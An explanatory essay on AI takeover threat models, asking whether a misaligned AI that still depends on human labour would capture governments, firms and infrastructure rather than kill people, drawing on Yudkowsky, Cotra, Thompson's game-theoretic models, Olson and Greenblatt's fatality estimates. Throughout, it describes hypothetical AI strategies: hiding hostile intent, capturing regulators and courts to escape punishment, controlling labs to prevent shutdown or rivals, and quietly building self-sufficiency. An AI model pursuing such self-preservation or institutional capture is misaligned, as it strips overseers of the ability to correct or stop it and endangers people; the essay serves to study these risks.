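# AI takeover by capturing institutions: what a misaligned AI that still needs people might do

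## Why an AI that needs people has reason not to kill them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Researchers who worry about this usually have in mind a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with what its developers and users intend. In the most extreme version, the AI kills all or nearly all people. It could also capture institutions, gaining effective control of governments, firms or infrastructure while they continue to operate. People would still go to work and courts would still hear cases, but the AI would control the important decisions.

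Which of these is more likely may depend on how much the AI needs human labour, skill and institutions to keep its hardware running and replaced. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in his 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines" that such dependence might protect people. He thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because their existence would depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) used that sentence as the starting point for a mathematical model and reached a much more guarded conclusion.

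### Everyone dead in the same second

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling "over dead within the same second". In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill them on a timer. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because a smarter system would presumably find something better.

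AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in a post that a transformative AI (TAI), a system powerful enough to remake society, would gain nothing by killing everyone in a society like today's. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI", the group wrote. Its argument starts with electricity, which AI systems draw from a grid. People run the power plants, replace the many parts that break, and manufacture the replacements.

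An AI would also need to replace its chips. AI Impacts puts the working life of GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, at about 5 to 7 years. Making new ones takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with steps spread across many countries and only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, so an AI could not learn all of it from manuals. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations that have tried to copy it have struggled.

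Some of these needs are more urgent than others. A power grid without operators would fail soon, whereas a stock of working chips would give an AI years to learn how to make more, provided it had its own source of power and some robots. The limited lifetime of chips is therefore a weaker reason for the AI to spare people than its need for electricity and the shortage of machines that could do repairs.

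A bigger problem with the reply is that AI Impacts quotes Yudkowsky's line about sudden death without the premise that opens his paragraph. He claims there that a sufficiently capable system will easily reach overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". The machines in his example run on sunlight, and by the time they strike, the AI no longer needs people. A reader of the forum version of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, made the same objection, that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence.

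The suicide argument therefore gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone only if the AI still needs people, knows that it does and has long-term aims. Yudkowsky could accept that. He and AI Impacts disagree about how quickly, and how secretly, an AI could stop needing people. Dependence might last only weeks if the AI could invent a technology that bypasses the industrial economy, but it would last years or decades if the AI had to automate mines, power stations and chip factories one after another.

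### Objections and workarounds

In its post, AI Impacts considers four objections to its own argument. The first is that an AI might work out by itself how to run the supply chain. AI Impacts replies that perhaps it could, but it could be confident only after trying, and killing everyone before then would risk its whole future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human hands would not be enough either, because most people have such hands and still need a long time to learn a trade.

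AI Impacts argues that people would notice if an AI first tested the skills it needs to survive without them. An AI's hidden motives may be very hard to detect, but people could see it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid. This seems the weakest of the answers, because people may well have asked the AI to do that work. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it, so an AI could learn what it needed in the course of ordinary business, without alarming anyone.

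The most important objection for institutional capture is that an AI could enslave or persuade the people with the right skills until it had learned those skills itself. AI Impacts answers that it would need all of the relevant people, and that winning over so many in so many countries is much harder than winning over a small, selected group. That is true if the AI has to convince them one at a time. But a technician in a Taiwanese chip factory already fills orders for customers she has never met and does not need to approve of. An AI that controlled the firms placing the orders and paying her wages would have her labour without having to persuade her.

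Finally, an AI might not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts points out that the usual case for expecting an AI to seize power assumes it has long-term goals, and survival helps with almost any long-term goal. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. But AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

A commenter on an AI Impacts blog post complained that it doesn't try to see the problem from the AI's side and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The commenter suggested imagining a person with the sort of influence that people might realistically give AIs within a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking whether that person could do anything to help an AI keep running without humans. The comment gives no examples, but possible ones include overstocking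 spare parts, investing in a robotics supplier, and building the next data centre beside its own power plant, all of which any board might approve on their merits.

Replies to the forum version suggested other ways an AI could stop depending on people. It might find a much simpler way to make chips, or own enough automated industry to give it years to learn repairs. One reader expected the quickest and least resource-intensive route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping a number of humans around, possibly for several generations. Another worried about incompetence. A fairly weak AI might act like a villain from fiction and seize computing, communications and power without thinking it through. Needing people would not deter an AI that didn't realize it needed them. It could do enormous damage and later find nobody left to do the maintenance it requires.

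### How long an AI will need people

The suicide argument stops working once AI becomes self-sufficient, a term Ajeya Cotra (2026) introduced in *Self-sufficient AI*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. She defines a self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could survive and grow if every human died. It would have to repair and eventually replace its power plants and buildings. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres to hold them. Over longer periods it would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

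Being able to do the work would not be enough, because if people had kept the job of running power plants for themselves, their sudden death might leave an AI without electricity even if it could in principle run the plants. Cotra regards this as a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations almost as soon as they can. She also argues, as AI Impacts does not, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world, and hold it firmly, while still relying on people for key physical tasks. AI systems could therefore take control before they were self-sufficient enough to survive killing everyone.

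In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided AI's progress toward not needing people into stages. She applies them to AI production, meaning everything from chip factories to power plants. At "adequacy", machines can just about produce something on their own, but removing the humans would still wreck output. At "parity", removing the AIs would do more harm than removing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. An AI's reason not to kill people therefore weakens gradually. An AI that killed everyone just after adequacy would survive, but in a ruined economy. Between adequacy and supremacy, people are useful to the AI but not indispensable.

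Forecasts of when AI might become self-sufficient differ widely. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years. She had earlier given it a 2.5% chance for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

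Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and had written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he saw no need for a hardware breakthrough. Humanoid robots face harder problems, because human hands have a far better sense of touch and human bodies work for decades, while a prototype may need repair after days. Even once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and that the AI is improving fast. She also doesn't rule out that superintelligent systems could skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines. This is close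 to Yudkowsky's mechanism, and disagreement about it explains part of the gap between their dates.

Lee and Cotra also argued over unwritten knowledge. Lee said that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could start badly and improve by trial and error. Her first answer weakens AI Impacts' argument more than Lee's, because people would be teaching the AI the skills whose absence was supposed to restrain it.

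Cotra then asked about a weaker milestone, whether a thousand unskilled people could sustain an AI population if they wore cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee agreed that directed labour of this kind might work a decade or more before full self-sufficiency if people were willing, though he doubted they would be and hoped they would not. He rejected the figure of a thousand and suggested tens of millions. Cotra explained that she was picturing millions of robots, with only thousands of humans filling the gaps, but Lee still disagreed. He argued that somebody has to climb the telephone poles, crawl under the floors, and be at the mine in Chile if the AI needs a resource from it. Machines might do 99% of each job and still need a person standing by at every site. He was less sure of the upper end and allowed that the total might be millions or hundreds of millions.

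Cotra guessed that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production system, count how many humans "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", and track the figure over time. She thinks that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough for a takeover.

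The number of workers an AI needs also affects what a takeover would look like. An AI could hold a few thousand workers in a handful of guarded compounds, but not tens of millions spread over every continent and dependent in turn on farmers, doctors and teachers. Wages, contracts, police and governments already get people in such numbers to do what distant strangers need. If Lee is right about the number, an AI that wants the labour has good reason to keep those institutions intact. If Cotra's smaller figure becomes realistic, it could do without most of them.

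### Other things a dependent AI could do

Needing people gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to capture institutions. It might wait instead. Yudkowsky has described an AI that hides every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, and moves only when further delay would gain it almost nothing. If companies are building robots and automating factories, an AI could do its work well, stay out of trouble and let them finish. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Fortune (2023) that the most likely way for AI to kill people is an attack after they have "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", rather than one "out of the blue".

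An AI that waits can end up capturing institutions without ever deciding to seize power. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will willingly give AI control of power grids, finance and other vital systems because it performs better, and will miss the chance to take control back. Institutional capture therefore depends on whether people could still overrule the AI, not on how it gained its position. But waiting is risky for a misaligned AI, because its developers may retrain or replace it, and a rival AI with other aims may take control first.

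The AI could also bargain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the economic case that even a powerful, greedy AI may gain by leaving people productive. Being worth something to an AI does not guarantee good terms, however, as Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows with a simple model. Let θ be the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it loses nothing without them. Let b be the share of all resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI, and k the share that keeps human labour and institutions functioning. If the AI places no value on human welfare, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

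θ < 1 − max(k, b).

If b is a fifth and k a tenth, such a division exists until the AI is 80% independent, but people will not necessarily get it. As the AI's bargaining power grows, they end up with either what a tenth of resources buys or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better. This can leave them worse off than before AI, even while the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni also finds that interchangeable suppliers undercut one another, so the leverage goes to whoever controls an input the AI cannot get elsewhere. The few companies that make the most advanced chip-making machines would have this leverage, while the workers on Lee's telephone poles mostly would not.

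Lo and Zhao reach a compatible result by considering natural selection among AI systems. When AIs depend on people, selection favours AIs that benefit people, but only if people direct their help towards those AIs in particular. Without such targeted help, dependence may still stop AI from driving human numbers to zero, because AI systems that cannot recover from breakdowns on their own decline along with the people who repair them. Human numbers could still fall to a low level.

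An AI that needs people could still kill many of them without causing the economy it depends on to collapse. If it needs tens of millions of workers, they would be roughly 1% of humanity or less. The number of others needed to feed, train and care for those workers is unknown, so any estimate of deaths in a takeover depends on a guess. Large-scale killing would also warn the survivors, who would still be running the power plants.

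An AI might combine several of these courses. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over one country through human puppets as a step towards killing everyone. The AI builds an army of robots there, then attacks everyone else with biological weapons. The essay also raises the possibility of an AI ruling without robots by enslaving people and never killing them off.

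The best reason for a dependent AI to seek control, rather than wait or trade, is that the people who keep it running can also turn it off. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats dependence as a source of conflict for this reason, since an AI exposed to shutdown has an incentive to control or bypass its overseers. People can also build a competitor. *But why would the AI kill us?* counts this among the motives for extermination, because a humanity that has produced one superintelligence could produce another. An AI that still needed people could deal with this threat by controlling the laboratories, the chip makers and the officials who regulate them. Capture therefore makes most sense for an AI that expects to need people for years and also cannot safely wait that long, and dependence alone does not establish the second condition.

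Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still doubt that any of this will save people. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Yet the AI in the book's story needs help for a time. According to The Spectator, it gathers human cults, pays organised criminals and sets up a laboratory in a remote barn before it becomes fully independent. It works at the edges of society and leaves the main institutions alone, so it is an example of hiding more than of capture.

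Telling these possibilities apart in a given case requires answering three questions. What does the AI need people for, and how many does it need? Does it capture a firm, a ministry, an army, software that everyone uses, or nothing at all? How would people notice what the AI was doing, and could they undo it while the AI still needed them?

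## An economic model of an AI that lives off human output

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when a misaligned AI would gain more by sparing people than by robbing them. The AI in his model is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as it can, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's famous example, and needs zinc, which people own. The zinc stands for anything an AI might want from people, including chips, labour and political power. Thompson starts with people who are strong enough to punish the AI, then takes away their advantages one at a time and works out whether the AI would still hold back.

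### When people can punish theft

In the simplest version, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or pay to punish the AI. Punishing means taking the zinc back and fining the AI, capping its electricity or computing, or cutting off its internet access.

| The AI | People | The AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
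| Buys the zinc | Do nothing | E | Their best result |
| Steals the zinc | Do nothing | S | −H |
| Steals the zinc | Punish the AI | −P | −C |

The AI does best when it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, because it saves the price of the zinc, and worst when it steals and people punish it, so S > E > −P. People's best response to theft depends on whether C, the cost of punishing, is smaller than H, the harm of losing the zinc.

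Solving such a game starts from the last move. If C is smaller than H, people will punish a theft. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, since E is better than −P. If C is larger than H, people won't punish a theft, so the AI steals every time. Thompson compares this with ordinary crime, which societies partly tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. He concludes that even an AI with alien aims will obey the law when obeying is the cheapest way to get what it wants.

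The AI in this game cannot change C or P, but a real one might. If it gained influence over regulators, courts or electricity companies, it could make punishment more of a burden on people and milder for itself. An AI that fears punishment therefore has a motive to capture the institutions that punish. Thompson says the same logic covers an AI that wants political power, but stealing enough political power, unlike stealing zinc, also removes the means of punishing the theft. The game also assumes that people always see what the AI has done, but even a harsh sanction would do little to deter an AI that could steal in secret.

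### When people can move to a rival

Thompson next makes the AI too strong for any government to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. The game now repeats every year forever. People can flee by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's territory, and they do so permanently if the AI ever steals everything. The AI can now also "skim", taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

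Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything in the first year, s what it can take in each later year once people have left, and T what it gets each year by skimming. Thompson assumes that S > T > s, and that even s is more than the AI would get from honest trade, so it never trades. Let δ be its discount factor, the weight it puts on income a year away compared with income today. Skimming pays when

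T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output the AI would lose by driving people away. The right-hand side is the extra amount it could take today. A patient AI, with δ close to 1, skims some of the output instead of taking that extra amount.

Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs attract people by robbing them less. This market needs at least one rival AI that takes less, and people must be able to bring their productive capacity with them when they move. A programmer could perhaps do that, but a mine or a hydroelectric dam can't be moved. An AI that controlled a government could also close the border to stop people from leaving.

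### When people have nowhere to go

In the next version, people have no exit and no moves in the game, because the rival AIs have colluded or one of them dominates. The AI can trade, steal everything, or "tax" people by taking only part of what they make, so that they have a reason to make more. The same inequality as before determines whether the AI holds back, but here output falls after a theft because people with nothing to gain stop working.

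Thompson took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. They taxed heavily, kept much of the money, and had no more right to it than any other robber. But one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress roaming bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

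Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. His victims expect to lose whatever they make, so they make little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year, and he collects more if people keep enough to make work worthwhile. He also has reason to forbid killing and maiming, since each person is a source of tax. Olson called this stake in what his subjects produce an "encompassing interest". A ruler who receives a third of any rise in national income will pay for public order, or anything else that makes the country more productive, until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to national income, because his third of that just repays him.

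The same self-interest makes him take as much as he can. He raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf hunting elk.

An AI in this position would want working institutions. Thompson suggests it might even limit itself with a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or due process before it takes anything, because people who feel secure invest more. Olson was more doubtful about such promises. An autocrat can overrule any judge, so nobody can enforce his promises or fully believe them. Similarly, a court under an AI's control could protect citizens from each other but not from the AI.

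There is some evidence that armed groups behave as Olson predicted. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) studied eastern Congo, where rising demand for coltan, a bulky mineral that miners cannot conceal, led armed groups to settle at the mines, offer protection and collect taxes. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and taxed people there. Having such a group in charge raised welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a 2006 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Are stationary bandits better?*, doubted Olson's argument because it treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. A paperclip maximiser is closer to Olson's ruler than Stalin was, but an AI with aims for how people should live or think might accept a great deal of lost output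 to achieve them.

Rulers also need to expect to stay in power. Olson pointed out that a king who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. At the extreme he becomes a roving bandit again, so his subjects have good reason to sincerely wish him a long life. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developers to retrain it next year, or a rival to displace it, has a short horizon no matter how long its files survive.

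Some alignment researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that, on this model, an AI of that kind would plunder if it became powerful anyway.

The long horizon that would make a secure AI a milder ruler could also make it harder to remove. Olson argued that people rarely overthrow an autocrat just because they would be better off without him, since each rebel bears the whole risk of rebelling and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Autocrats fall for other reasons, such as a crisis over who should succeed them. An AI that never died might never face such a crisis.

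### When the AI has to pay first

In the last version of Thompson's model, the AI has only one chance to take anything. This could happen if many AIs had weak claims on the same people and none could count on next year's output. The AI would seem certain to steal, because it would have no future output to protect.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes a solution from west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century, reconstructed from the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax for exporters on the coast. They controlled the supply of guns and could usually have robbed the villages they visited, so the villagers kept few goods in stock and asked for payment in advance. A caravan could not steal ivory that nobody had hunted for yet, but it could hand over cloth, alcohol or tobacco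 and come back for the ivory months later. Until then, it had a reason to keep the villagers alive and safe from other caravans.

In Thompson's version people decide first whether to make a large surplus or only enough to live on. If they make a surplus, the AI takes it. If they make only enough to live on, there is so little to steal that the AI would do better to ignore them. It could also pay now for zinc that they will make later. Let E be the value of the zinc to the AI, I the value of ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere, and β the weight it puts on zinc that arrives after a wait. Paying in advance is worthwhile when

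β ≥ I/E.

People then deliver their output, because otherwise the AI would come back and take what little they have. If the AI is less patient, it ignores them and they live at subsistence.

Thompson describes each of his cases as worse for people than the one before, but his own payoffs contradict this. People get the same top payoff when the AI pays in advance as they do from honest trade, but they lose part of their output every year when the AI taxes them. This is because they can refuse to produce in the credit game but can refuse nothing in the tax game. Thompson does not explain why an AI with a lasting stake could keep people working when an AI with a single chance could not. If the second AI could force people to work, it would have no reason to pay in advance. Thompson does consider slavery, and argues that an AI that owned people would still feed them, educate them and treat their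 illnesses if this increased what it could extract in the long run.

In Leeson's evidence, the method failed for villages whose wealth consisted of slaves and livestock. They could not run down their stocks in the same way, and impatient traders plundered them. The credit arrangements rarely appear in travellers' accounts from the first half of the century, when slaves were the more important trade, and become common only as ivory, rubber and wax took over. An AI that wants human labour wants the people themselves, so its position is closer to the slave trader's than to the ivory trader's. Power stations and chip factories are also hard to hide or to leave unbuilt until someone pays. The caravans could not take back the cloth, alcohol and tobacco they paid with, because villagers soon used them up, but an AI that paid in computing time or in money held at a bank it controlled could cancel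 the payment afterwards.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If any one is missing, taking everything is no longer in the AI's interest. The conditions are not fully independent, because an AI that captured governments could bring about the first two by itself. The third could arise without any change in the AI's character, as machines took over the work that people do for it.

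### How the approach of replacement changes the sum

A made-up example, not taken from Thompson's paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year. If the AI takes everything, it gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. If it takes 40% a year, people keep working. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the AI values the tax at 40 this year, 36 next year, 32.4 the year after, and so on, which adds up to 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400, four times what it gets by taking everything at once.

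The model can also include a 50% chance each year that machines become able to do everything people do for the AI, after which human output adds nothing to its income. If the AI's income from the machines will be the same whether it has plundered people or spared them, that income doesn't affect the choice. Next year's tax then counts for only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of this year's, and restraint is worth 40/(1 − 0.45), or about 73. Plunder still yields 100, so the AI gains more by plundering.

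| Yearly chance that machines make people unnecessary | Value of restraint | Value of plunder |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 100 |
| 10% | 211 | 100 |
| 20% | 143 | 100 |
| One third | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 73 | 100 |

With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for the AI only while the yearly chance of self-sufficient AI is below one third. The AI's aims and patience are the same in every row. Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. If that chance is spread evenly, it comes to about 7% a year, and restraint would still be worth about 250. But the yearly chance would probably rise as robots and automated factories spread. An AI could tax people moderately for years and then change course within a year or two, so people could infer little about its future behaviour from its earlier restraint.

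The AI's best choice depends heavily on two of the model's assumptions. If people build the machines, robbing them would delay the day when the AI can do without them, which gives it a further reason to wait. And some of what people own, such as land, metals and power stations, would still be useful to the AI after the machines arrived. If everything it could seize kept its value, the AI would do better to tax people this year and take everything next year, for a total of 40 + 90 = 130.

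Armed groups have turned from taxing to plunder in much this way. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues followed groups in eastern Congo that by 2009 were taxing, administering and protecting remote villages. An international military operation then permanently stopped the groups from taxing those villages regularly, and the groups began seizing villagers' property by force. According to the working-paper version by Henn and colleagues, this did not happen where the state negotiated with the rebels instead, though negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy.

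If machines replaced the human output an AI relied on, its incentives would change in the same way as those of the groups in Congo that lost their future income to soldiers. The study also suggests a risk in trying to undo a takeover. If people threatened an AI's long-term hold on power without removing its ability to do harm, an AI that had been taxing them could start taking everything.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that has become self-sufficient. It would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But the AI he describes is indifferent to what people own, so it is not clear what they could offer it.

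### What people would keep

A population can be worth taxing and still be very poor. According to *Preindustrial inequality* (2009), most people in preindustrial societies lived at or just above subsistence, beneath a small rich class. Many of these societies had rulers with the lasting stake that Olson describes.

In the example above, people keep 60% of what they make. Suppose instead that they would go on producing 100 a year while keeping only 10, because they had no other way to eat. An AI that took the other 90 would value restraint at 900, and restraint would remain its better option until the yearly chance of replacement reached almost 90%. An AI that can take more of what people produce therefore has more reason to keep them alive. People here are more likely to survive when they are left with less, which Thompson's description of the AI as a "rational autocrat" tends to obscure.

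Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people useful even to an AI that is better than they are at everything. Comparative advantage means that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is more productive at every task, provided each specializes in the tasks where it gives up the least other output. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours and the other needs 50. If the more productive country makes extra buns and trades them for hot dogs, the times fall to 25 and 45 hours. Thompson argues that an AI could likewise leave zinc to people and spend its own time on interstellar engineering.

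Yudkowsky argues that the arithmetic assumes both parties exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but feeding them was not always profitable. An AI would compare what people produce with what it could produce itself using the land, energy and sunlight that keep them alive.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Matthew Barnett, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar argument in terms of wages. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task. In his model, output is Y = AL^aK^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. If AGI works as extra labour, L rises and, with capital and technology unchanged, the wage falls. For example, if a is 0.6, a tenfold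 rise in labour would cut the wage by about 60%.

Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years because AGI would also build factories and improve technology. In the long run, though, he expects limits on land, energy and further invention to push wages down. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He points out that people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity. But if an AI had captured the government and the firms, it would decide whether those payments continued.

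The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) also expects computing power to set the value of human work once AI can do every economically valuable job. In his model, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages could still be good if computing remained valuable. But Olson's ruler protects his subjects because his income depends on them, whereas in Restrepo's model nearly all of an AI's income would come from computers, so people might be worth something to it but very little compared with everything else it owned.

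Thompson's model also leaves out any danger that people pose to the AI. Once they can no longer punish it, they only produce, leave or stop working, and never find a way to shut it down or build a competitor. A yearly risk of revolt would reduce the AI's expected income from taxes in the same way as a yearly chance of replacement, so in the example a risk above one third would make plunder more profitable than taxation. The AI could also lose everything else it had in a successful revolt. An AI could therefore decide that people were well worth taxing and still kill them out of fear, and the model has no payoff for that choice.

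## One estimate of how many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on several motives for killing, including fear of resistance. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), he estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. The 50% figure is an average over many possible outcomes, ranging from almost no deaths to the death of everyone.

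Both figures assume that a takeover has happened, so they are hard to compare with the better-known "p(doom)" estimates, which usually give the chance of an AI catastrophe happening at all. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people who quote a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Greenblatt defines a takeover as an outcome in which AIs hold effectively all power. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. An AI that captured the world's governments, spared everyone for a century and then killed them all would therefore count towards the 25%.

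### How the estimate fits together

Most of the extinction risk in the estimate comes after the AIs have taken over. They would probably build factories and power plants very quickly, which could make the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. People would die unless the AIs had some reason to protect them. Greenblatt thinks protecting them would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and a patient AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even a very slight motive to keep people alive might be enough.

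He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a motive, and a 20% chance that it would fail to save people anyway, because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or neglected such a small priority. This leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have the motive and it saves people. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

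An AI might also want to kill or alter people as an end in itself. Humans feature heavily in the data that AIs learn from, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. Finally, AIs might kill people to win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people die in expectation, including from extinction |
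| Active motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including from extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation, if expansion does not kill everyone |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die in expectation |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. In the other 75% or so of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds another 26 percentage points, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

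These numbers are personal guesses. Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" and doubts that moderate disagreement about the numbers should change what anyone does. In a later reply to a reader, he was more pessimistic, giving a 35% chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity and a 25% chance of something close to extinction. If the 25% refers to expansion alone, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third.

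His optimism about expansion also depends heavily on trade, possibly with aliens. In the same reply, he put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own reasons at 35%, and the chance that trade would provide a motive at 75%, with some conditions. The AIs might expect to meet an alien civilisation that would pay to find humans alive, or they might take part in acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each do what the other wants because they expect the other to reason in the same way. If the two motives are independent, the chance of having at least one is 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%, which is very close to his original figure. Without trade, the chance of a motive is 35%, and allowing for the same 20% chance of failure reduces this to 28%. Expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in roughly 70% of takeovers instead of 25%.

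A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the *Notes* put the chance that AIs would care even "a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15%. That included about 1% for preferences left over from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10% for dealings with aliens. The commenter argued that making an AI really care about people would require most of alignment to go right, and then there would probably have been no takeover. If these odds are right, expansion would kill most people in about nine out of ten takeovers.

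Another reader objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight amount on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might have to give up an entire galaxy to save the Earth, and it might always prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would actually give up the small share of resources needed, and that people often behave like this. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

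Most of this argument is about a period after the AI has stopped depending on people, since an AI able to boil the oceans no longer needs anyone to repair its power lines. Dependence mainly affects how many people the takeover itself kills, which Greenblatt thinks could be a majority of humanity or almost nobody.

### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to be more likely to kill a large share of humanity. A very powerful AI could take control and keep it whatever people did, so it would gain little by killing them. A weaker one would have to worry about people fighting back, and might need to kill many of them to make victory likely enough. An AI that had gained only part of the power it wanted could kill for the same reason. The risk also grows with the number of hostile AIs, because any one of them that would benefit from a pandemic could start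 one.

An AI's dependence on people may not make a takeover bloodless. An AI that needs human workers because it lacks robots also has nothing of its own to guard a data centre or stop an engineer from cutting the power, so it has reason to fear the people it needs.

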